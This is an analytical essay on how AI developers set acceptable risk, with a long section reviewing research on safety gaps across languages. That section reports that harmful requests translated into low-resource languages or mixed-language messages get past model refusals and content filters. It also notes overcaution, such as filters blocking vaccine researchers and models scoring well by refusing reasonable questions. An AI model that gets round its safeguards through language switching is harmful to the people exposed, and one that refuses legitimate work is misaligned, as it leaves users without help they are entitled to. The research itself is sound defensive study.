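Outside experts can catch a company that underestimates a danger. An expert can say that a model makes a biological attack twice as likely, but has no special authority to say whether the people exposed should accept that increase. None of the procedures includes a step in which those people, or anyone representing them, say how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's "other stakeholders" could include them, but OpenAI would consult them to help assess the danger or the safeguards, and it doesn't have to consult them at all.

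The companies also do not ask the people who lose out from too much caution. Filters against biological weapons can also block a scientist who is working on a vaccine. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting trusted users bypass some filters, but the company decides whom to trust. A scientist at a famous university may find it easier to prove that their work is legitimate than a scientist at a small laboratory in a country where Anthropic has no staff.

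### How marginal risk lets the total rise

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. Google DeepMind considers marginal risk when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards. This may well be true, as it was for the developer whose rival was about to release a tool just as useful to scammers.

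A limit on the risk each release adds does not limit the total, because each release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and each of five developers will release a model if it adds no more than 0.3 percentage points. If every release adds the full 0.3, the first raises the risk to 1.3%, the fifth to 2.5%, and another round of five to 4%. If society's limit is 2%, the fourth release exceeds it, even though every developer stays within its own limit.

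The total risk can also stay high when each company adds almost nothing to it. Suppose one developer releases a model with poor safeguards, which raises the risk from 1% to 2%, and four others then release models that are just as useful to attackers. Each of the four can truthfully say that it added very little risk. A year later, the first developer can truthfully say that keeping its model available adds very little, because attackers could use the other four instead. The risk would fall back to 1% only if all five withdrew their models.

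Stelling and colleagues note that when companies judge themselves against their competitors, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. They quote a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company might reduce its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

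Some of the baselines are fixed. OpenAI tests how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines stop a company from overlooking a dangerous ability just because it has become common. But if a model crosses a threshold against Google's baseline, Google can still accept the risk, partly on the grounds that other public models are just as dangerous.

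Anthropic has the strictest rules of the three about this kind of argument. If it decides that the total risk from AI systems like its own is high, but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

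Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one company's restraint would protect anyone. But total risk matters more to people who want to know how much danger they are in, because they have little reason to care whose model an attacker might use to kill them.

### Scoring the frameworks

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, shows how little the companies had written down about their own risk tolerance. The team, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

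The table gives each company's overall score and two narrower ones. "Setting a risk tolerance" covers whether the company states the most risk it will accept and how it arrived at that level. "Consultation" covers whether it asks the public or regulators about that level.

| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
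| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

No company scored 25% or higher on setting a risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% on consultation for mentioning research and information shared in industry forums, which falls well short of consulting the public.

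The companies that did best on tolerance had at least described the harm they wanted to prevent. Meta listed specific catastrophes, and xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of them gave the highest probability they would accept, so OpenAI's definition is compatible with accepting a one-in-1,000 chance of such a disaster or a one-in-ten chance. Stelling and colleagues suggest a limit that includes a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

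The assessment has limits. It covers only what companies wrote, so a company with good internal practices but a vague policy would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Under the team's weights, consultation counts for less than 1% of the total score, so a company could score 99% without consulting anyone outside.

Some of the texts have also changed since the team scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy and Google's September 2025 policy, before OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* existed. The newer documents contain more about process, and OpenAI now estimates both the probability and the severity of several kinds of harm. But neither that framework nor the current Anthropic and Google policies include a maximum acceptable probability or a procedure for asking the public to help choose one.

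### How aviation regulators set a limit

Regulators, rather than aircraft makers, set the limit on risk in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart expect any system failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them.

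If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 30 million hours in total, so at the aviation limit of one failure per billion flight hours, a failure would happen about once every 33 years. Nobody could do the same calculation for an "acceptable" level of residual risk. The aviation limit also stays the same when a competitor builds a less safe plane, so Boeing can't defend a dangerous design by pointing to a more dangerous one.

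Even a public limit depends on honest and competent calculations, and the manufacturer does most of them. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, which rated a failure of the plane's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic. Two crashes, after takeoff from Jakarta in 2018 and Addis Ababa in 2019, killed 346 people. Most of them came from outside the United States, whose regulator had been the first to approve the plane.

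AI developers also lack the evidence that aircraft makers have. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and look up how often similar valves have failed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI supports requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues a major training run, but expects the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. This is a good reason to doubt any precise estimate of AI risk, but a regulator can still set the limit and make the company show that it can meet it.

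### Whose safety the outside rules cover

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They also promised to explain how, if at all, they involve the public. A home government can represent its own citizens, but most countries have no frontier developer, so the promise gives their governments no particular role.

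Companies have mostly shared information with their home governments. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection, while G42 promised more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. They also list six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but hadn't published a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models people use in many countries, hadn't signed.

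The European Union protects its own population more directly. Under its AI Act, a "systemic risk" must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or its effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code requires them to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the regulator checks a limit the company has proposed.

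OpenAI assigns responsibility for compliance by jurisdiction. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU code, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A US company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI's framework names no equivalent body for people in Nigeria or Brazil.

California's law, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The victims don't have to live in California, so an attack that killed 60 people in Manila could count. But California officials enforce the law, and they answer to Californians. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer that stands to gain $2 billion from a release, as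 in the earlier example, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.05% of the benefit. A developer can also lower its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

These rules can also protect people elsewhere. Building one set of safeguards is often cheaper than building a different one for each country, and a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon in Paris will usually refuse in Nairobi too. But this protection is a side effect, and if a company finds it cheaper to offer a safer version only where the law requires it, people elsewhere have no regulator of their own in the process to object.

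### Why developers set the limits themselves

AI companies set their own limits partly because they started before governments did. According to GovAI, their frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the companies had waited for lawmakers, they might have had no written limits for several years, and lawmakers would have had less to build on.

The science is also changing quickly. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A rule written into law in 2023 could by now require the wrong tests. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible policies may suit companies that are still learning how to manage these risks, even though that flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to hold them to account.

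Developers mainly cite competition as their reason for not binding themselves to a stricter limit. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a strong argument against relying on one company's restraint, but it supports a common limit set by an outside body much more strongly than separate limits that each company sets for itself.

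Anthropic largely agrees. It thinks it would probably be best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough, and if countries coordinated their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, it wants to remain free to respond to what its rivals do.

A developer probably knows better than anyone else what its model can do, so it is the right one to ask how likely harm is. But that knowledge doesn't tell it how much risk other people would accept, just as knowing how likely a dam is to fail doesn't tell its engineers how much danger the people in the valley would accept in return for cheaper electricity. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged something close to this when it wrote that choosing the right capability thresholds would require "the input of broader society, including governments". Its framework of April 2026 contains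 no procedure for getting that input from the public.

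## How much risk the exposed will accept

If a developer did ask the public how much risk to take, people might not choose a stricter limit than the company's, even though they would suffer most of the harm and see little of the profit. In the models of extinction risk by Jones and Bostrom, poor or sick people had good reason to accept more danger than comfortable people. Research on what people actually say and do is also mixed.

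### Voluntary and imposed risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much danger people will accept by looking at how much they already live with. He compared accidental deaths from technologies in public use with their benefits. His method assumes that society reaches an acceptable balance by trial and error. If cars kill too many people, for example, drivers and voters demand changes until the roads are safe enough, so the number of remaining deaths shows what people will tolerate. Starr is best known for his hypothesis that people demand stricter standards for risks they haven't chosen.

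This method's weak point is that people may put up with a danger they don't find acceptable. A family may live next to a polluting factory because it can't afford to move. Starr himself recognised part of the problem, warning that authorities or dogma can influence how much involuntary risk the public accepts.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable from each. They thought most of the current risks were too high. They also saw little connection between risk and benefit, which counts against the idea that society had already found the right balance between the two. Members of one civic group can't be taken to represent all Americans, but their answers show that people may live with a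 higher death rate than they would choose.

It is also hard to separate a lack of choice from other things people dislike about a risk. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, a 1988 document by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that people may judge a danger more harshly if they can't see it for themselves, don't understand it, particularly dread it or couldn't escape it. The revised edition of 1992 suggests that people tolerate the idea of electrocution at home, which then killed about 40 people a year in Britain, more readily than the idea of poisoning. A nuclear accident has all of these features and is also imposed on people, so strong opposition to nuclear power doesn't show which of them matters most. An AI-assisted biological attack would have most of them too, while an online scam is more familiar.

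### Who sees less danger

People also differ in how dangerous they think the same technology is. For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz surveyed 1,512 people in the United States by telephone. Respondents rated the health risks to the American public from 25 hazards, such as nuclear power, pesticides and alcohol, on a four-point scale. White men gave lower average ratings than white women, non-white women or non-white men. Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. This counts against a biological explanation for the gap between white men and white women.

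A minority of white men produced most of the difference. When the researchers set aside the 246 with the lowest scores, the other 370 had the same average as everyone else. They then compared the attitudes of those 246 men with those of all the other respondents:

| Attitude | 246 low-scoring white men | All other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that society may impose a very small risk on individuals without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
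| Agree that government and industry can be trusted to manage risks from technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Disagree that local residents should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |
| Disagree that the public should vote on issues such as nuclear power | 28.5% | 16.7% |

Even among the men who saw the least danger, fewer than a third agreed with imposing very small risks without consent. As a group, they were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, but differences by race and sex remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and politics. Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men may see the world as safer because they run many of its risky technologies and gain from them, but the survey couldn't test this properly.

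People with less power may also be right to see more danger. About 65% of non-white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 45% of white respondents.

However, the 25 ratings measured how dangerous people thought each hazard was, not how much danger they would accept. An AI company's staff and its critics might both refuse to run a 5% risk of disaster and still disagree about a release, because the staff put the risk at 1% and the critics put it at 10%. Better evidence could settle that disagreement, but not one between people who agree that the risk is 3% and disagree about whether to accept it.

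### Britain's limits for workers and the public

HSE wrote its 1988 document because of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE agreed that the final judgment belonged to the people who bore the risk as well as to experts.

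In HSE's terms, tolerating a risk is different from accepting it. People who accept a risk will take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate one live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly and want it reduced further where possible. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applies the idea to industry in general, with these guidelines for one person's chance of dying in a year:

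| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between the two levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Above the upper level, HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, except in unusual cases. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

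HSE had two reasons for protecting the public more strictly. Workers know the risks they run and have some choice about them, whereas people who live near a plant do not choose to face its dangers. The public also includes people who are especially vulnerable. HSE observed that people may choose large risks for themselves but want the risks others add to their lives to be much lower. It estimated that someone who spends five hours every weekend rock climbing alone has a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it each year, 100 times the limit for the public.

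Like Starr, HSE started from what people already put up with. It took the workers' limit from the most dangerous jobs that substantial numbers of people did, such as roofing and work at the coalface. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. HSE then judged that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, but gave no calculation for the factor of ten. Michael Barnes, an inspector at a later inquiry, proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted that as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because the stations could meet it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry as a whole.

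A limit on each person's risk still allows many deaths if enough people are exposed. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 each, a plant with 10,000 neighbours would kill about one a year, and a technology that exposed a billion people would kill about 100,000. HSE therefore has a separate guideline for large accidents. It treats the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

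HSE says the limits for individuals "rarely bite". Construction workers had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit. Public concern often matters more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license companies that run adventure activities. Few people had died in such activities, but a public consultation had supported the change. Canoeing trips are hardly imposed on people the way a nuclear plant is, but people still expected a very high standard of care from organisations that looked after the young.

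In Jones's model of AI, Americans would accept a risk of extinction of up to about 1.7% a year in return for 10% annual growth. That is 170 times HSE's limit for the public, mainly because Jones's limit rises with the benefit, whereas HSE's upper limit normally doesn't. Someone whose income would double every seven years, as it would at 10% growth, might think HSE's limit far too strict.

### Choosing for other people

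A company might set a looser limit than the public wants because it gains more and loses less, as the incentive formula suggests. It might also do so because people are more careless with other people's lives and money than with their own. Psychologists have tested the second explanation by asking people to make the same risky choice for themselves and for someone else.

*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 such studies with 7,576 participants. In each, the person affected had no say in the choice. The table gives the size of the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's choices vary. Researchers usually consider 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

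| Kind of choice | Difference | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.01 | No significant difference |
| Medical | 0.30 | Safer for others |
| Relationships | 0.57 | Riskier for others |
| Financial, overall | 0.04 | No significant difference |
| Financial, losses only | 0.26 | Safer for others |

The overall average is close to zero partly because the medical and relationship studies had opposite results. Doctors tended to choose more cautiously for patients than for themselves, and parents did the same for their children. But people were bolder for a friend than for themselves about things like asking out a possible partner. One theory is that people choose for others what society approves of, which tends to be caution in medicine and boldness in romance. If that is right, an industry's culture could affect how much risk its managers accept for other people, and managers who admire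 speed might accept more.

Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes an earlier meta-analysis by Atanasov, in which people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when losses were possible (a difference of 0.33), but not when they could only gain. They were also more cautious when they and the other person could affect each other. Without that reciprocal relationship, the difference was 0.11 and not statistically significant. An AI developer has no such relationship with most of the people its product could hurt. But the studies with and without a reciprocal relationship didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that lacking one makes people less careful.

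*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) is another large meta-analysis. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports that it found an overall difference of only 0.10 between the risks people took for themselves and for others, but differences of 0.66 to 0.78 in studies that used hypothetical choices with high stakes. Mayiwar then tested 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and managers in local government and a large hospital. Participants chose between a safe plan and a risky one in situations such as pension investment or layoffs, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference in how much risk they took, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects much smaller than 0.66. Wording had a larger effect, as people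 took more risks when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains.

These experiments give little support to the idea that people are generally reckless with others. However, most of the financial studies involved tiny sums, and nearly all the medical and relationship choices were hypothetical. Very few studies asked people to choose for a group, let alone for millions of strangers. The studies also compare choosing for oneself with choosing for someone else, whereas an AI company profits from the risks it takes with other people. A manager who would be careful with a stranger's health when nothing else was at stake might be less careful if a bonus depended on the release. Batteux and colleagues mention one experiment in which people took more risk with someone else's investment than with their own, but stopped doing so once they had to account for their decisions.

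Being cautious on someone's behalf does not always help them. If a patient would prefer a riskier treatment that might cure them, a doctor who chooses the safer one has set too strict a limit on risk. A regulator who believes they are acting responsibly could make the same mistake with a medical chatbot.

### What surveys about AI ask

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The interviews took place from 24 to 28 September 2026, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% to 54%).

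In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add that 27% thought the pace was about right. Around eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Some people must therefore want both, but the survey didn't ask how much of one they would give up for the other. People may also want AI to slow down for reasons other than safety. Nearly as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under control.

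*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites other American polls with similar results. In one, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin concludes that the vast majority of people are unwilling to make the trade Altman described, in which the world accepts some bad things for AI's benefits.

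The last poll is about a different trade, safety standards at the cost of slower progress. A person could agree to that and also accept that some people will use AI for scams. The answers suggest that most Americans would set a stricter limit than they think AI companies have set, but not how strict, because none of these polls measured the highest probability of any particular harm that people would accept. Someone who says AI is developing too fast might accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe, or none at all.

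A more useful survey would follow Fischhoff and colleagues and ask separately about perceived risk, expected benefit and acceptable risk. It could also ask about scams and loss of control separately, since people might tolerate one much more than the other. Tiny probabilities are hard to picture, and HSE reports that many experts thought the public couldn't grasp them. HSE explained one in a million as about the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, and a survey could use a similar comparison.

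These polls also cover only Americans, who live in the country where most leading AI companies are based. People elsewhere could want a stricter limit on risk because they gain less, or a looser one because they need the technology more.

### Few alternatives and little information

Interviews outside the richest Western countries give some support to the second possibility. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, describe a project at the University of California, Berkeley, on how lawyers, teachers and journalists use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries. Interviewees in the Global South (countries mostly outside Europe, North America and Oceania) tended to use LLMs for more ambitious work and view them more positively. Those in the Global North were typically more averse to risk.

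One reason is that LLMs had begun to fill gaps where lawyers, teachers and journalists were scarce. In Mexico, where some schools had only one computer, one teacher asked students to check ChatGPT's answers to maths and physics questions. In South Africa, journalists used LLMs to write routine stories, which left them more time for reporting. Lawyers don't take part in Singapore's small claims tribunals, so a chatbot there gives people legal information they might otherwise have to pay for.

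The interviews covered 56 people in 24 countries, too few to show what a whole country thinks. The countries weren't all poor, since Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are among the richest in the world. Most of the people interviewed were choosing to use the technology, often on behalf of others. A client may lose a case because a lawyer relied on a bad translation, and readers may act on a false weather report that a journalist published. A professional's enthusiasm therefore doesn't show that clients and readers would accept the same risk.

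Even when people take a risk only for themselves, their choice depends on what else they could do. Suppose two tenants are each trying to recover a $1,000 deposit, and each would have a 45% chance of success with a chatbot's help. The first tenant's town has a free legal clinic that would raise the chance to 60%, so relying on the chatbot would cost that tenant $150 on average. The second tenant's town has no clinic, and a tenant acting alone would succeed only 30% of the time, so using the chatbot would gain that tenant $150 on average. The second tenant will probably use it and the first probably won't, even though the chatbot makes the same mistakes in both towns and the two tenants may feel the same about risk.

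The second tenant's choice shows that the chatbot is better than nothing, but it doesn't show that the tenant finds its mistakes acceptable. Whether the choice counts as consent to those mistakes is a separate question. Banning the chatbot would leave the tenant $150 worse off, so an outsider who wants to protect people in this position has to offer something better. But a developer would also be wrong to take heavy use in poor countries as proof that people there are happy with the risk, because they may never have had the option of a safer chatbot.

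People may also accept a risk because they don't know how large it is. If the chatbot misunderstands local law and gives the second tenant only a 20% chance, using it costs $100 on average compared with acting alone. The tenant would still use it, believing it helps. Better information could also make people more willing to take a risk, if they had overestimated the danger of a useful tool. Some educators in Mexico told Popken and Raman that they had received no guidance on using LLMs at work. None of the AI companies Popken and Raman interviewed reported having evaluated harms in many countries at once, so even a user who asked might not get a good answer.

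The same doubts apply to HSE's limit for workers, which assumes that they know the dangers and have some choice. A miner in a town with one employer may know exactly how dangerous the coalface is and still have no other way to earn a living. HSE's definition of tolerating a risk also requires confidence that someone is controlling it properly. Neither the miner's presence at work nor the tenant's use of a chatbot shows that they have that confidence.

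## Safety differences between languages and how averages hide them

People can judge a risk only if somebody has measured it, and developers have done most of their safety testing in English. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models, though it can have many speakers, as Hausa and Yoruba do. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Yoruba, its English and Yoruba users face different risks.

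Researchers usually compare a system's safety across languages by failure rate, the share of test requests that get an unsafe response. They choose requests that are hard to handle safely, so a 20% failure rate in a test doesn't mean that a fifth of everyday conversations include an unsafe response.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach put harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 in English and in translation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in low-resource languages. In high-resource languages, the requests succeeded less than 15% of the time, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that a model was about three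 times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user meant no harm.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, complicates this picture. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, running each at several settings, which mainly control how random its answers are. Each of the resulting 61 configurations received each of 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses, and two people who checked a sample agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts at least 93% of the time.

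Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language. These came from six of the 16 models, mostly versions of xAI's Grok. Across all the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Excluding responses where Grok didn't understand the request changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between English and Bengali. The English weakness also appeared on a second set of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes it.

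Pooling all the configurations makes English look like the most dangerous of the ten languages, even though most configurations did worse in some other language. Averaging across models can be as misleading as averaging across languages, because failure rates also varied widely between models. One DeepSeek configuration failed on less than 3% of prompts, one GPT-4o mini configuration on 6–7%, and one Grok 4.1 configuration on about 28%.

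Even a separate average for each language hides differences between prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model that separates an AI model's robustness, a prompt's difficulty, the language's overall effect, and the language's extra effect on that particular prompt. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts they compared were harder to handle than in English by more than the language's overall effect could explain, as were 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. Many of the largest gaps involved theft, property crime or weapons. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a language's average failure rate scored 0.53 at predicting whether responses would be unsafe, while the full statistical model scored 0.94.

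The study has some weaknesses. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked, which covered three languages. Another AI model classified 14% of the English prompts as mostly or entirely harmless, so a model could improve its safety score by refusing reasonable questions. Most of the models tested were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

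Some newer models show no gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on English prompts with scores on a larger set in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both, while the other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower on the larger set. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. But a quarter of the larger set is in English, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49, a drop of 0.16 rather than 0.12. The perfect scores are progress, but they don't show how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 behaves in languages outside the set.

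Tests in West African languages have found much larger gaps, but on less evidence. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful prompts per language. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. With only 14 prompts, one different answer changes the rate by about seven percentage points. If the model refused five of the 14 Igala prompts, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from 16% to 61%.

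Faruna gave the requests local cultural settings in the four West African languages but not in English, so the settings could account for some of the gap. The scoring program also looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", and could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The gap is large enough to deserve a proper test, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Speech models show a similar pattern. In *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight systems in five languages, 5.1% of responses were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Open models accounted for much of the difference.

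### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because it fails to detect that the request is harmful, or it might detect the harm but still not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tests these two explanations by giving three small open models harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful ones.

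| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

Aziz and colleagues then examined the long lists of numbers that a model turns a prompt into as it reads. They found a pattern in these numbers that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in high-resource languages, and scored every prompt on how strongly it showed the pattern. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in languages like English, so fewer of them reached the range where the model normally refuses. If this is right, developers may be able to fix many of these failures by adjusting safeguards the model already has.

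*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports less hopeful results. It measured how much of the internal signal linked to refusal in English survived in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and found less than 10% in nearly every combination of model and language. The main exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. A weak signal can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so this finding is partly compatible with that of Aziz and colleagues. However, in several tests the signal pointed in the wrong direction, which is harder to reconcile with the more hopeful result. Oppong and colleagues started from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues combined ten high-resource languages, which may explain some of the disagreement.

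*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) concludes from earlier research that safety fixes made only in English often fail to carry over to low-resource languages. It also finds that safeguards weaken sharply when people mix languages in one message, an ordinary way of writing in much of the world.

A model can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six models and 38 languages, on subjects from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, they compared the probability the model gave to a reply that agreed with the user and to one that disagreed or refused. The models favoured the agreeable reply more often in the five least-served languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource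 ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M.

The increase was no smaller on safety-critical topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on those topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. The models didn't write their own replies in this experiment, so the figures show a leaning rather than how often a user would receive bad advice.

Sarvam-M had the largest increase in the least-served languages, but it did slightly better in the middle group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in high-resource languages. Its developers had trained it for some of the languages in the middle group. Gemma 3 12B had almost no gap between the middle group and high-resource languages. Poor safety in a language like Hindi is therefore not inevitable, and depends partly on which languages a developer decides to work on.

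### Filters that fail in both directions

Many companies use a separate program to screen messages for harmful content. Sabadin and colleagues tested five such programs in 11 languages, using public test cases that native speakers had written or checked. Some cases expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but looked like hate speech, such as a message that quotes an insult to condemn it. The table gives results for two of the programs in four of the languages. Hindi appears in Latin script, as many people write it online.

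| Language | PolyGuard: harmless cases flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless cases flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| German | 65.4% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 15.9% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

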